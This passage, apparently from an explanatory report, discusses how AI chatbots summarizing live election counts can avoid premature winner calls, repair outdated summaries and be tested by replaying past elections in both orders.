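A separate program could enforce the rule about "won". Before an answer goes out, the program would look for words such as "won", "defeated" and "flipped", then check the race's record for a call with a name and a time. If it found none, it would make the model rewrite the sentence with "leads". This would have stopped Grok's answers on Ohio and North Carolina in 2024. A word list would miss phrases such as "is cruising to victory", so a second model should probably read the answer too. Where a call exists, the summarizer can often link to the reasons for it. When the Associated Press called the Senate for the Democrats in 2022, it published an explanation of the decision.

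Data for a required field may not exist. If the ballot type is unknown, the answer should be "unknown", because the model may guess if the field is left empty. The outstanding vote should also be given as a range. Akashic publishes a central estimate and a cautious upper one, and uses them for different purposes. If the central estimate in the invented election is 350,000 ballots and the upper one is 400,000, the Democrat needs 58.1% of the remaining vote under the central estimate and 57.1% under the upper one. A race is mathematically over only when the lead exceeds the upper estimate.

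For each hour of the night, the record of how a state's early counts have leaned should give the direction and size of the later shift, the number of elections it is based on, and the counting rules at the time. Georgia's 2020 record, for example, should have expired when the state changed its reporting rules. The summarizer should make a much weaker claim when the record covers one comparable election than when it covers five.

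All the totals in a contest must share one time stamp. If a summarizer takes them from a single update, it can't combine one candidate's old total with another's new one. According to Google's help page, sections of its results feature can differ by up to 30 seconds, which hardly matters.

### Repairing a summary that has gone out

The method that Zou and colleagues tested on StreamSum changes the outdated words in a summary and leaves the others alone. It works in three steps:

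1. A detector reads the old summary beside the updated reports and scores each word, or piece of a word, for how likely it is to need changing.
2. The system replaces the highest-scoring words with blanks.
3. A second model fills the blanks from the updated reports, using the surviving words on both sides as a guide.

The researchers trained the detector on artificial mistakes. They took a correct summary, hid parts of both the summary and its source, and had a model fill the gaps in the summary. Because the model had only part of the source, many of its guesses were fluent but unsupported. The detector learned to flag any wording that differed from the original, so it can also mark a harmless paraphrase as an error.

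An automatic score from 0 to 1 measured how well the full reports supported each summary. The outdated StreamSum summaries averaged 0.54. The main repair method raised this to 0.69, and writing a new summary raised it to 0.86. Repair kept much more of the old text. Its average edit distance from the old summary was 0.31, where zero means no change, compared with 0.87 for a new summary. The fastest repairs took less than half a second, but the main method took almost eight seconds, about as long as writing a new summary.

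For vote counts, accuracy should take priority over speed. Eight seconds hardly matters when counties update every few minutes, so a summarizer should rewrite the answer from the latest record. It should also show readers which words changed, as the repair method does. Editing a sentence that was already right can damage it. In a separate test on conversations, repairing only the riskiest quarter of the summaries gave a higher score than repairing all of them (0.88 against 0.86).

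A public note should separate corrections from updates. A correction is for a mistake, such as "Correction, 12:40 a.m.: an earlier alert said that Rogers had won. No news organization had called the race." A new batch of votes is an update, and labeling it a correction would suggest that the earlier count was false. The update should give the old total, the new one and the kind of ballots added. The summarizer must also send a corrected alert to everyone who received the first version.

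Zou and colleagues call for human oversight where summaries may affect real decisions, but nobody could review every answer on election night. Checking ChatGPT's two million redirection messages from 2024 at 30 seconds each would have kept about 350 people working around the clock for two days. A small team could instead review one standard answer for each close race, the notes on each state's counting rules, and every alert that contains the word "won". The chatbot would then build its replies from the approved answer, and a person would review it again when a race was called or an odd total came in.

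### Replaying an old election in both directions

A replay test gives a summarizer the recorded updates of a past election one at a time and saves the summary it writes after each. The tester then repeats the run with the updates in reverse order, which changes the early totals but not the final ones. Vaz and colleagues ran this test on human participants using Georgia's count. StreamSum comes close to a replay test for AI, but its examples have only two stages.

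Both orders are necessary because a bad rule can look excellent in one of them. Suppose the ballots in the invented election arrive in ten updates of 100,000 each.

| Rule the system follows | Election Day ballots first | Mail ballots first |
|---|---|---|
| "The current leader will win" | Right after 2 of the 10 updates | Right after all 10 |
| "Later votes will help the Democrat" | Right after all 9 partial counts | Wrong after all 9 |

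A company that tested only the second order might conclude that its chatbot never picks the wrong winner, and if it tested only the first, it might think the chatbot understood the count when it had only memorized a slogan. A system that looks at the ballot types should get the direction of the shift right in both orders.

The data in the reversed run has to match the new order. If the mail votes now come first, the ballot-type field has to show that. The tester can leave the state's real past lean in the record for one run and remove it for another. If the record points to Democratic gains but the remaining ballots are all from Election Day, a good summarizer should rely on the ballot type over the record.

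Memory of past results is a bigger problem when testing a model than when testing a human volunteer. A current model has been trained on the 2020 result in Georgia, so it could name the winner without using the updates. The tester should change the names of the candidates and places, and multiply all the vote totals by the same unusual number. Live search must be off so that the model can't look up the result. The 2026 counts can also be used to test any model trained before November, if someone saved the updates at the time, as Curiel and colleagues did in 2020.

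The tester should score each kind of failure separately. For each update, the tester can check whether the summary named a winner before a race call, copied the totals and time correctly, mentioned the outstanding vote, and gave a cause that the data don't support. The tester can also send the same update twice. If "narrow lead" becomes "commanding lead" the second time, the change came from the model, because no new votes had arrived.

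The tester should also ask in several ways, including "who won?" and "why did the Democrat lose?", because both ChatGPT and Copilot behaved differently when people reworded their questions. Asking five questions after each of ten updates, in two orders, produces only 100 answers per race, so a company could run dozens of past races each time it changed the model or the feed.
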